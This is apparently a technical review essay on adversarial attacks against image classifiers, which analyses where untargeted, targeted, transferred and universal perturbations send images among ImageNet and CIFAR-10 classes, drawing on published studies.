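The score gap matters most when ε is small. As ε grows, the weight difference matters more, which favours classes unlike the correct one. Suppose the hound trails the basenji by 2 and has a weight difference of 2, while the truck trails by 6 and has a weight difference of 4. The hound's boundary is 1.0 away and the truck's is 1.5 away. But at ε = 3, the hound can lead by at most 4 and the truck by 6. When ε is above 2, the image with the highest margin loss is always classified as a truck.

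PGD might not find that image. If it starts at the source image and reaches the hound first, the hound soon has nearly all the weight in the gradient, and PGD keeps making the image more like a hound. To reach the truck, it would need a favorable random start or a loss that explicitly targets the truck. A larger budget therefore puts more distant classes within reach, but doesn't guarantee that an untargeted attack will reach them.

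### Why strong evaluations aim at top-ranked classes

An untargeted attack can fail because it moves towards a class it cannot reach when another is within reach, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with an "image" that consists of a single number and a linear classifier with three classes. Within the attack's budget, decreasing the number makes the classifier choose one wrong class, while increasing it only brings the other wrong class closer. A margin attack that starts at a random point increases the number half the time and fails at the edge of the budget. With two random starts it succeeds 75% of the time, but only 25% of the time in a less favourable version of the example.

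Their solution, MultiTargeted, runs a separate attack for each wrong class k, maximising z_k − z_y. In a linear classifier this difference is also linear, so the attack cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum if the set of allowed images is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its members). Gowal and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, trying every wrong class always finds the best possible attack. They also ran a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers. With two random starts, ordinary PGD succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where success was possible, and in 92.39% of those where only one wrong class could be reached.

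On ImageNet, trying every wrong class would take 999 attacks per image, so Gowal and colleagues limit their MultiTargeted attack to the T wrong classes with the highest scores. They compared it with ordinary untargeted PGD on three networks trained to resist attacks, using a budget of 16/255 and the same amount of computation for both methods. MultiTargeted was stronger on all three networks from T = 2 upward.

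Croce and Hein use the same idea in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks proposed as a minimum test for any new defence. Two of the four target the nine wrong classes that score highest on the source image. One of these two uses a loss that divides the margin by a difference between other scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect. On an ImageNet network with 63.4% accuracy on unaltered images, its untargeted version reduced accuracy to 32.0% at a budget of 4/255, and the targeted version reduced it to 27.7%. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the targeted version had nine targets and the untargeted version had five random starts.

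Most of those 36 comparisons give no information about ranking, because CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes and the top nine include all of them. On ImageNet the top nine are less than 1% of the wrong classes, so the improvement there is more informative. In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) also try their targets in order of score, because they find that a targeted attack is more likely to succeed when its target starts with a higher score.

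These results support the idea that high-ranked classes are usually easy to reach. They do not show that the highest-ranked class is the nearest, because an evaluation that tries nine classes works well if it can reach any of them. The labels from an AutoAttack run are also not a fair sample of where untargeted attacks go, because two of its attacks choose their targets from the top of the ranking.

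Schwinn and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 19 CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, and found that most misclassifications were between a few pairs of classes. The networks mistook cats for dogs and cars for trucks, and vice versa. The attack made all the networks classify one image of an ambulance, labelled "car", as "truck". But the networks also confused planes with ships, and deer with frogs and birds, which Schwinn and colleagues attribute to similar backgrounds.

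They saw this narrowness as a weakness of the attacks and designed a loss called Jitter, which adds random noise to the network's outputs so that the attack explores more classes. On the network where they examined this, Jitter reached noticeably more classes than the attack they compared it with. It was also the strongest of the four losses they tested on all 19 networks, although it usually led the next best by about half a percentage point. On the network where it led by the most, 13.8 points, much of its advantage over cross-entropy came from rescaling the scores, which cut accuracy by about 34 points. Adding the noise cut it by a further 10.6.

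Classes that an untargeted attack does not reach are sometimes within the budget too. Some of the concentration comes from the loss function. However, CIFAR-10 is a limited guide to ImageNet because it has one class for all dogs, so it cannot show whether attacks move images between breeds.

### Where the linear picture breaks down

Deep networks are nonlinear, so the direction that closes a gap fastest changes as the image changes. The class nearest at the source image may not be nearest a few steps later, so DeepFool recomputes the distances at every step.

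A similar formula gives a minimum distance to each class in a deep network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide the score gap by the fastest rate at which it can change, known as a Lipschitz constant, instead of by the weight difference. No change smaller than the resulting distance can give the image that label. In a linear classifier this guaranteed distance is the exact distance, but in a deep network the boundary may be much farther away. If the hound's guaranteed distance is 1.0 and its true distance is 3.0, while the truck's are 1.5 and 2.0, the attack could reach the truck first despite the hound's smaller guaranteed distance.

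Some networks behave more like linear classifiers near an image than others do. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's score rises in a mostly straight line from a source image to its adversarial version. Gowal and colleagues found nearly linear behaviour in CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial images. A similar network for MNIST's handwritten digits was much less linear, and ordinary PGD with many random starts did slightly better against that network than MultiTargeted did.

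The theory also takes the network's ranking of classes as given. It can explain why an attack reaches a class that was already near the top, but not why that class ranked there. Often the two classes are related, as with the basenji and the Ibizan hound. The reason can also be a shared texture, as with brain coral and jackfruit, or something in the background. An attack that ends in the runner-up class may therefore end far from the original class in WordNet, and finding out how often this happens requires counting real misclassifications.

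## Counts from adversarial images transferred between models

In theory, a small change to an image usually moves it to a class that the model already ranked highly. Ozbulak and colleagues counted how often this happens and how often the new class is related to the correct one. They collected 289,244 cases in which an adversarial image made on one ImageNet model fooled another, and recorded which wrong class the second model predicted.

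### The experiment

The researchers used five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Large). Vision transformers are a newer design that cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. From the 50,000 validation images, they kept the 19,025 (38%) that all seven models classify correctly.

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper by largely the same team, explains how the team made the adversarial images. For each source image, their program picked a wrong class at random and ran a targeted attack toward it on the source model, with up to five tries. It checked the models' labels after every step and kept the successful version with the smallest change. The PGD budget of 38/255 was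 therefore an upper limit that images did not have to reach if they fooled a model early.

The count covers only untargeted transfers, in which the target model's wrong label differs from the chosen class. The researchers tallied targeted transfers separately. An image that fools several target models counts once for each, so the average source image appears about 15 times in the data.

PGD produced 173,549 of the cases and CW produced 115,695. Seven models make 42 pairs of a source model and a different target model. If each attack was tried once per image on each pair, there were about 1.6 million attempts, and 18% of them succeeded.

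### Most images went to a class near the top of the ranking

In 59.6% of cases, the new label was already among the target model's top three classes for the unaltered image, and in 71.1% it was among the top five. The correct class ranks first, so the top three include only two wrong classes and the top five only four. A wrong label chosen at random would be among them 0.2% and 0.4% of the time, respectively.

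Second and third place account for 59.6% of the cases, while fourth and fifth add only 11.5%. This steep drop fits the theory that the runner-up is usually the easiest class to reach. But the remaining 28.9%, or about 84,000 cases, fell below fifth place.

The paper's text gives 215,717 cases in the top five, or about 71%, but 215,717 is 74.6% of the total. The error is probably in the count, because the separate tables show 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for CW, which average 71.1% when weighted by the number of cases. If so, the count is about 10,000 too high.

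### Superclasses and chance

For each superclass, Ozbulak and colleagues also counted how many images stayed inside it. Of the cases that began with a picture of a canine, 84.6% ended in another canine class. They note that larger superclasses naturally have higher rates, but they give no chance baseline. For a superclass of n classes, the chance that a random wrong label stays inside is

$$b = \frac{n-1}{999}$$

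Leaving out the cases that reached the chosen class does not change this, because that class was itself random.

There are two simple ways to compare an observed rate r with b. The ratio r/b gives the number of times more often than chance an image stayed. It has a built-in limit, because a superclass with a baseline of 40.9% can't exceed chance by more than 2.4 times. The other measure avoids that limit by asking how much of the distance between chance and 100% the observed rate covers:

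$$\frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

The result is 0% if images stay as often as expected by chance and 100% if they always stay. The table shows both measures for the counts of Ozbulak and colleagues.

| Superclass | Classes | Stayed inside | Chance | Ratio to chance | Distance covered | In target model's top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% | 2.2 | 83% | 72.8% |
| Artifact | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% | 1.7 | 78% | 70.2% |
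| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 | 82% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12.3 | 70% | 71.3% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 42.7 | 51% | 75.9% |
| Musical instrument | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% | 15.4 | 37% | 74.1% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 0.5% | 63.8% |

The large number of dog breeds explains only a small part of the result for canines. Chance accounts for 12.9 points of the 84.6%, and the canine rate still covers 82% of the distance from chance to 100%. Canine images have a much higher raw rate of staying among their relatives than feline images, but feline images did so at 43 times the chance rate, a higher multiple than for canines. Canines are still ahead when measured by the share of the distance from chance to 100%. A paper that reported only the multiple or only this share could give a misleading ranking.

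The baseline assumes that all 999 wrong labels are equally likely, which is not true of a trained classifier. A basenji is likely to have several close lookalikes among the other canines, while a tiger has fewer possible lookalikes. Some of the gap between 84.6% and 51.3% may therefore come from how finely ImageNet divides dogs, even after the correction. A stricter baseline would be how often the second-ranked class for the unaltered image is already in the same superclass. Ozbulak and colleagues do not report that figure.

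The most surprising row is Mechanism. Only 45 of its 2,814 cases ended as another mechanism, and chance alone would give about 31. Yet 63.8% of the cases ended in a class that the target model had already ranked in its top five, so the attacks did not scatter these images across the 1,000 classes. Machines are similar, with 80.3% of cases ending in the top five but only 19.6% ending as another machine. For buildings, the figures are 76.5% and 19.3%.

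In every superclass in the tables, about 60% to 80% of the images ended in the top five, while the share that stayed inside the superclass ranged from 1.6% to over 90%. The model's ranking of classes therefore predicts where an image will go much more consistently than WordNet does. A low within-superclass rate, such as the one for Mechanism, may be due more to how WordNet groups its classes than to the attack.

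### Animals and artifacts

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that categories under Organism have considerably higher within-superclass rates than those under Artifact. At the top of the tree, however, the rates are almost equal, at 90.0% for Organism and 89.3% for Artifact, and their order depends on the attack. Artifact is slightly ahead with PGD (90.2% against 89.6%) and behind with CW (87.7% against 90.6%). After the correction for chance, Organism leads with both attacks, because Artifact has 112 more classes and so a higher baseline. The lead is modest, at 83% against 78% for the two attacks combined.

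The claim holds up much better lower in the class hierarchy. The table pairs superclasses of similar size, so the rate expected by chance is about the same for both superclasses in each row.

| Under Organism (classes) | Stayed inside | Under Artifact (classes) | Stayed inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine (130) | 84.6% | Device (125) | 33.7% |
| Bird (59) | 71.4% | Structure (57) | 41.8% |
| Arthropod (47) | 67.1% | Clothing (49) | 38.8% |
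| Reptilian (36) | 62.8% | Equipment (37) | 20.7% |
| Insect (27) | 56.9% | Musical instrument (26) | 38.6% |
| Aquatic vertebrate (16) | 44.5% | Water craft (15) | 42.1% |
| Feline (13) | 51.3% | Electronic equipment (13) | 12.6% |

The animals are ahead in every row, though fish are only just ahead of boats. Wheeled vehicles, at 58.6%, are also fairly close to the arthropods. Two-thirds of the device images left Device, but about nine in ten artifact images remained artifacts, so most of those that left were probably classified as another kind of artifact.

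A likely reason is that members of an animal family tend to share a body plan, while WordNet often groups artifacts by function. Boats and wheeled vehicles are exceptions, because their function largely determines their shape. If so, the difference between the two branches has as much to do with how WordNet groups the classes as with the attacks. This explanation also fits Peychev and colleagues' complaint about WordNet.

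On a poster about the study, Ozbulak and colleagues describe most of the errors as "genuine misclassifications that semantically make sense". The counts support this for animals. Across eight non-overlapping groups (canines, felines, primates, hoofed mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and invertebrates), 71% of cases stayed inside their own group, and the figure is still 61% without canines. The description is harder to defend for artifacts. Among artifact groups of moderate size, all except containers and vehicles kept fewer than half of their images. When an artifact label does "make sense", it is usually because the model had ranked it highly, which can happen because of the background.

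### Results for each target model

The overall figures combine seven very different models. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, two of the weaker ones, account for 44% of the cases that began with an image of an organism, while the two transformers account for 16%.

| Target model | Organism cases | In top 5 | Canine: stayed inside | Canine: in top 5 | Bird: stayed inside | Bird: in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
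| AlexNet | 23,841 | 86.8% | 81.7% | 87.7% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| SqueezeNet | 41,266 | 75.4% | 80.2% | 76.5% | 65.3% | 73.6% |
| VGG-16 | 25,580 | 68.7% | 85.5% | 71.3% | 78.3% | 68.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16,477 | 75.3% | 91.0% | 79.9% | 76.6% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17,487 | 70.8% | 87.7% | 74.2% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| ViT-Base | 13,952 | 55.6% | 85.7% | 64.0% | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| ViT-Large | 9,018 | 62.0% | 88.4% | 68.3% | 63.6% | 49.4% |

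The uneven numbers have little effect on the average. If every model had equal weight, the top-five share for organisms would be 70.7% instead of 72.8%. But the share differs by 31 points between AlexNet and ViT-Base. When a transformer misclassified a bird, the new label was outside its top five more than half the time.

On ViT-Base, 85.7% of canine cases stayed among canines but only 64.0% ended in the model's top five classes, so at least 21.7% went to a canine class outside the top five. On AlexNet, more canine cases ended in the top five than stayed among canines. Which measure makes an attack look milder therefore depends on the target model.

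The study doesn't test why the transformers differ. They may have been harder to fool, as their smaller numbers of cases suggest. The images that did fool them may then have needed larger changes, which can move an image to a more distant class. The models also differ in training and accuracy, so the gap may not come from the transformer design itself.

### How the design affects the figures

Every perturbation in the study was aimed at a random class, which for a canine image was another canine only about one time in eight. The images still ended up in canine classes, so the concentration arose on the target models, not from aiming at similar classes. For example, the target models classified canine images perturbed toward "tow truck" or "teapot" as other dogs.

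Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, found something similar when they ran targeted attacks directly on three networks. When they aimed at the class least similar to the correct one, the label changed in close to 80% of cases, but at most 44% reached the chosen class. Attacks evidently often miss a distant target even when the images aren't transferred between models.

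The attacks aimed at randomly chosen classes, which also limits what the counts can show about ordinary untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack may start out toward a closely related class, so its images may stay inside the superclass even more often. On the other hand, the counts leave out images that reached the chosen class, and for most superclasses that class was usually outside the superclass. Leaving them out can't have raised the rates of staying inside by much, because Ozbulak and colleagues describe targeted transfer on ImageNet as far rarer than untargeted transfer.

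The stopping rule probably matters more. Since the program checked the labels at every step and kept the smallest successful change, the recorded label is usually close to the first wrong label the target model gave. A real attacker who can't see the target model's output has to choose when to stop without it. Further steps could have pushed some images into other classes. The counts are therefore best read as showing where images first cross a boundary, which favours classes near the top of the ranking.

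The program used only as much of the budget as it needed, which also weakens the objection that such a large budget favours distant classes. The published tables don't group the images by the size of the change, so they can't show whether the images with the largest changes were assigned to classes further from their original one.

The selection of images could also have affected the counts, because it kept only those that all seven models, including AlexNet, classified correctly. Based on 50 validation images per class, about 66% of the bird images passed, compared with 49% of the feline ones, 38% of the canine ones, 32% of the artifacts and 20% of the beverages. Any dog photograph that a model confused with a similar breed was removed before the experiment began. This could have lowered the within-superclass rate for dogs, because the images closest to the boundary with another breed were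 missing. The selection also removed cluttered photographs, in which an unrelated object might have led to the wrong label, and that could have raised the rate.

Even so, the companion paper reports that 9,615 of the 19,025 surviving images, about half, were "fragile", meaning that their label changed under ordinary noise or a change of contrast. An adversarial perturbation may do little more to such an image than random noise would, and the new label may be the model's usual mistake. The tables combine fragile and stable images, so they don't show how much of the concentration depends on the fragile ones.

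Canine images make up 13% of the source images but 18% of the cases, because the average canine image produced about 21 cases, compared with 12 for the average bird or feline image. This has only a small effect on the figure for animals. The share that stayed inside falls from 71% to 69% if the eight animal groups are weighted by source images instead of cases.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

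Studies define untargeted transfer differently. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) counts every case where both models are fooled, whether or not they give the same wrong label. Ozbulak and colleagues count only cases where the labels differ. Their count would leave out many of an ordinary untargeted attack's successes if two models tend to make the same mistake.

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, measured how often they do. They took images that both models classify correctly and that, once altered, fool the source model. They then sorted the target model's answers into three outcomes:

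- The target model is unfooled if it still predicts the right class.
- It makes the same mistake if it predicts the source model's wrong class.
- It makes a different mistake if it predicts some other wrong class.

All the cases in the ImageNet counts above are different mistakes. Waseda and colleagues mainly used three ten-class datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar STL-10, and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes. They ran PGD and its single-step version on 2,000 images at a time, using both untargeted attacks and attacks aimed at random classes. To vary how similar the two models were, they used several architectures and trained each one three times, twice from the same starting weights and once from different ones. They also tested the adversarial images on versions of the source model saved earlier in its training.

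In most successful transfers, the target model made the same mistake as the source model. Across target models, the share of images that fooled the target and the share that caused the same mistake were strongly correlated, with correlations above 0.99. Both shares were higher when the two models were more alike. But different mistakes never disappeared. In targeted single-step attacks on STL-10, they made up about 20% of the outcomes even when the two models had the same architecture and starting weights.

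Larger perturbations led both models to make the same mistake more often, but the share of different mistakes stayed level or rose. This suggests that different mistakes don't come only from perturbations too weak to make both models predict the same class, since such mistakes should then have become rarer.

In one experiment, researchers altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with targeted PGD on ResNet-18 and tested them on VGG-16. They then repeated the attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together, so that each perturbation had to work on both.

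| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| VGG-16 unfooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| VGG-16 makes a different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| VGG-16 makes the same mistake | 426 | 842 |

With one source model, 63% of the images that fooled VGG-16 caused the same mistake. Random choice among the nine wrong classes would have given 11%. Adding the second source model raised the share to 80%, almost entirely because more images caused the same mistake, but many more images also failed to fool ResNet-18 itself.

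### Why two models give different wrong labels

Waseda and colleagues explain both kinds of mistake with "non-robust features", an idea from earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues. These are patterns in the pixels that help predict a class but mean nothing to a person. An adversarial perturbation can add the patterns of a wrong class to an image. Two models make the same mistake if they rely on the same patterns, but they can make different mistakes if the image contains patterns of two wrong classes and they give those patterns different weight.

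A small mathematical example shows how much the weighting matters. Two linear classifiers use the same 1,000 weak features, but one gives the most weight to the first features and the other to the last. Both are more than 99% accurate on unaltered data. If an attacker reverses only the first 500 features, the first classifier's accuracy falls below 10%, while the second's stays above 90%. With only two classes, the example can't show two fooled models making different mistakes, but Waseda and colleagues argue that the same reasoning extends to that case when there are more classes.

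To test the idea on real networks, they altered each training image so that one model would predict a random wrong class, Y1, and a second model would predict another, Y2. This worked on more than 90% of the images in most of their CIFAR-10 and STL-10 experiments. They then trained one new network with each altered image labelled as its Y1 and another with each labelled as its Y2, and tested both on unaltered images with the correct labels. Every training label would look wrong to a person, so the new networks could only succeed by learning patterns that the attack had added.

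On CIFAR-10 images designed to make ResNet-18 and VGG-16 err in different ways, a new ResNet-18 trained on the Y1 labels reached 51.3% accuracy, against 10% for guessing, and a new VGG-16 trained on the Y2 labels reached 71.0%. One image can therefore contain usable patterns of two wrong classes. But a ResNet-18 trained on the same Y2 labels reached only 10.2%, barely above guessing, and Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms also contribute. Because the images were designed to cause different mistakes, the experiment shows that this mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates in ordinary attacks.

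### Aircraft, and what they suggest about ImageNet

A dataset with ten broad classes has few closely related classes for a model to confuse. Waseda and colleagues therefore also tested on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of 10,000 photographs of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. The variants are grouped by manufacturer, which gives the set a simple hierarchy.

Untargeted attacks still caused the same mistake at a high rate, but attacks with random targets mostly caused different mistakes. Of the random-target images that transferred successfully from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, only 6.0% to 9.8% caused the same mistake, depending on the attack, though this is well above the 1% or so expected by chance. If ImageNet behaves the same way, Ozbulak and colleagues' definition leaves out few of the transfers from their own attacks, which also had random targets, but would leave out many more from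 an ordinary untargeted attack.

When the two models made different mistakes under the untargeted single-step attack, their wrong labels tended to belong to the same manufacturer. Under the targeted version, the labels more often belonged to different manufacturers. Waseda and colleagues suggest that targeted attacks are harder, so they rely more on patterns peculiar to the source model, which another model is unlikely to respond to similarly.

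This comparison is between the two wrong labels, whereas Ozbulak and colleagues compare the wrong label with the right one. It still suggests that an untargeted attack on ImageNet that changes the source model's label from one dog breed to another would probably lead the target model to predict a dog breed too, even when the two models disagree on which one. If so, the 84.6% rate for canines could be an underestimate for untargeted attacks. However, the aircraft results come from one small dataset, and the evidence about manufacturers is a chart of counts for a single pair of models.

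### Newer attacks and models

Attacks now transfer much better than they did in 2021, including to transformers. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a targeted attack built with CLIP and tests it on models that include the transformers ViT and Swin. On ImageNet, the attacker's chosen class was the model's top prediction in 67.14% of cases and among its top five in 95.43%. The paper attributes the gap to labels with similar meanings. In more than a quarter of cases, the chosen class was in the top five but another class ranked first, and that class was presumably often related to the chosen one. These figures show how close the attack came to its target, but not how close the new label is to the original class.

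Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than a hundred transfer attacks and test them under the same conditions. They use 1,000 ImageNet-style images and limit perturbations to 16/255, less than half the maximum that Ozbulak and colleagues allowed. They run untargeted attacks for ten steps. With ResNet-50 as the source model, a basic iterative attack fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of the images, ViT on 7.5% and Swin on 15.7%. GRA, a newer attack, raised these rates to 84.6%, 46.3% and 70.9%.

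ViT-Base and ViT-Large had the lowest top-five shares in the 2021 counts. Attacks like GRA now fool such models several times as often as the basic attack does, but Wang and colleagues' success rate counts any wrong label, so it doesn't show which classes the models predicted.

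## Attacks run directly on the tested model

In white-box attacks, no second network can affect the new label, as one could in the transfer experiments. Mopuri and colleagues compared seven white-box attacks in 2020. In 2021, Ozbulak and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet investigated which classes adversarial images end up in, although the 2020 study had already covered a good part of that topic.

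The four networks were CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet), GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Five of the attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. They are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD, DeepFool, CW, and I-FGSM-LL, which takes many small steps toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. The other two, UAP and GD-UAP, each compute a single perturbation and add it to every image. The budget of 10 steps per pixel value applied to every attack except DeepFool and CW.

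### How far the old label falls

The fooling rate doesn't show how far the old label falls, so Mopuri and colleagues define a fooling rate at rank K:

$$\mathrm{FR@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{pre-attack label}(i) \notin \text{top-}K\text{ post-attack labels}(i)\right)$$

At K = 1 this is the ordinary fooling rate. If an attack moves "basenji" from first place to second, it succeeds at K = 1 and fails at every higher K. Mopuri and colleagues computed the rate for seven values of K from 1 to 100 and summarized each attack by the area under the resulting curve. An attack that always pushed the old label out of the top 100 would presumably have an area of about 1.

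| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| I-FGSM-LL | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GD-UAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| UAP | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool and CW (each) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Across all 10,000 images, DeepFool nearly always just swapped the top two labels, and it never pushed the original label below third place. It stops at the decision boundary, where the old and new labels have almost equal scores, while PGD usually continues past it, so the old label keeps falling. The gap between 0.02 and 0.83 therefore reflects when the two attacks stop as well as where they send images.

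CW's 0.02 depends on how the researchers configured the attack, whereas DeepFool's 0.02 follows from its design. They chose a CW variant meant to give the original label as low a rank as possible, but it behaved like Carlini and Wagner's "best case" and usually moved images into the class that had ranked second. The optimiser's learning rate, which Carlini and Wagner's paper does not discuss, also made a large difference. On GoogLeNet, higher rates made CW stronger on all of Mopuri and colleagues' measures, but rates above 0.1 visibly distorted the images. For the comparison, the researchers kept a setting whose average perturbation was similar in size to those of the other attacks.

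Mopuri and colleagues note that the areas generally shrink from CaffeNet to ResNet-152, which they attribute to better architectures and training techniques. Most of that trend comes from the weaker attacks. FGSM's area drops from 0.70 to 0.19, but PGD's is larger on ResNet-152 than on VGG-19 and largest on GoogLeNet.

### How far away the new label is

Two further scores show whether an image's old and new labels are far apart. The semantic score is 1 if the labels' Wu-Palmer similarity is below 0.7, and the visual score is 1 if their cosine similarity is below 0.1. Otherwise, each score is 0. The attack's mean semantic or visual confusion is the average of the corresponding score over all the images.

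An image that keeps its label scores 0, because a class is identical to itself. The mean is therefore a product:

$$\text{mean confusion} = \text{fooling rate} \times \text{share of fooled images with a distant new label}$$

Suppose one attack fools the model on 95% of images and gives a fifth of those a distant label, while another fools it on 50% and gives three-fifths of those a distant label. Their mean confusions are 19% and 30%, so the second attack does more damage despite its much lower fooling rate. Under the thresholds, about 95% of all pairs count as distant, so an attack that chose new labels at random would have a mean confusion only slightly below its fooling rate.

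DeepFool and CW generally caused the least semantic confusion on the real networks, despite their high fooling rates. FGSM fooled fewer images but caused more semantic confusion, and PGD also caused more than DeepFool and CW. I-FGSM-LL caused the most of the five attacks that treat each image separately, as expected, since it pushes images toward the least likely class. The two universal attacks, UAP and GD-UAP, consistently caused strong semantic confusion.

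The rank of the old label is a poor measure of how far the new label is from it, because an attack can leave "basenji" in third place and still put an unrelated class first. UAP's area under the rank curve on GoogLeNet is 0.28, about a third of PGD's, yet Mopuri and colleagues found that universal attacks did more semantic damage than attacks tailored to each image.

The choice of score also changes which network looks most robust. ResNet-152 had the least semantic confusion of the four networks but the most visual confusion, while GoogLeNet had the least visual confusion. This may be because Mopuri and colleagues took the 0.1 threshold from GoogLeNet's distribution of cosines and applied it to all four networks. If ResNet-152's cosines are slightly lower overall, more of its label changes would count as distant. The semantic threshold also affects how much the attacks appear to differ. On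 VGG-19, the differences were clearest at high thresholds and almost vanished at low ones, because few pairs of classes are dissimilar enough to fall below a low threshold.

### Attacks on pictures of dogs

Mopuri and colleagues also attacked GoogLeNet on 800 validation images from 117 dog classes and counted how often the new label was another dog class. They describe the share as "significantly high" for attacks that perturb each image separately. Even the universal attacks moved some images from one dog class to another.

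The paper's conclusion states that strong attacks such as PGD "achieve significant fooling (> 85%)" by confusing similar, fine-grained classes that make up about 12% of the total. The 85% is ambiguous, but it makes more sense as the share of dog images that PGD moved to other dog classes. Dogs supply only about 12% of the images, so confusion among them could not produce an 85% fooling rate over all images. That reading would put the figure close to the 84.6% of canine cases that stayed among canines in the transfer counts. It would be a slightly stronger result, because its denominator would include any dog images that PGD failed to fool.

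PGD can have a large area under the rank curve even if it often turns one dog class into another. A dog image has 116 wrong dog classes, and Mopuri and colleagues tested ranks only up to 100, so PGD could push "basenji" out of the top 100 with only other dogs above it. Even success at rank 100 therefore doesn't show that an attack has moved the prediction out of the dog superclass.

The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and modern ones are far more accurate, so the levels of confusion may not carry over. An old network's second-ranked class may also be a worse guess than a modern network's. The findings that follow from an attack's procedure are more durable. DeepFool would stop just past a nearby boundary on any network, and its results were the same on all four. The warning about fooling rates doesn't depend on the networks' age either, because one pair of attacks with similar fooling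 rates and very different new labels is enough to show that the rate doesn't measure which labels images get.

### One perturbation for every image

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single small perturbation can change a network's label for most photographs. The method, UAP in the comparison above, starts with a blank perturbation v and goes through a set of training images. Whenever v doesn't change the network's label for an image, the method uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, adds it to v, and scales or clips v back to the allowed size. It repeats this until v changes the labels of enough of the images.

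With 10,000 training images and changes limited to 10 steps per pixel value, the resulting perturbations fooled between 77.8% and 93.7% of the validation images on six networks. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 training images, one for every two classes, fooled more than 30% of the validation set. Direction mattered much more than size in a test on CaffeNet, where a universal perturbation limited to about 4% of a typical image's L2 norm fooled 85% of the images, while random noise of the same size fooled 10%.

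To see where the images went, the researchers drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from class i to class j if the network labeled most perturbed images of class i as class j. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each cluster nearly all the arrows pointed to one class, which they called a dominant label. Two of the dominant labels were "great grey owl" and "pillow", according to *universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), a blog summary of the paper. Mopuri and colleagues later found that, under UAP, GoogLeNet assigned all 50,000 validation images to only 17% of the classes.

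Newer universal attacks concentrate the labels further. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) measured the share of perturbed validation images that received the most common label, and the share that received any of the five most common. Its attack is designed to make the features in the network's last layer differ as much as possible from those of the unaltered image. The DeiT networks in the table are vision transformers.

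| Network | Fooling rate | In the most common label | In the five most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| VGG-19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 81.1% |

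On GoogLeNet and both VGG networks, the most common label was "brain coral", even though the attack has no target class. The transformers were harder to fool than most of the convolutional networks, but DeiT-B assigned almost all the images that did fool it to one class. A single class can therefore dominate on newer designs too.

A score based on superclasses would be misleading for such an attack. Brain coral is an animal, so a picture of a dog, bird or snake that the model labels brain coral stays inside Organism, while a picture of a truck given the same label leaves Artifact. The attack would look harmless on organisms and severe on artifacts, although it treats both the same way.

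### Why a few labels dominate

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from most photographs. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. Their universal perturbation made VGG-16 label 90.1% of the validation images "brain coral". If that percentage matched the size of the label's region, brain coral would fill most of the space, and random noise should often produce that label too. But random noise that changed 42.7% of the labels produced "brain coral" for only 50 images, which is also the number of real brain coral pictures in the validation set.

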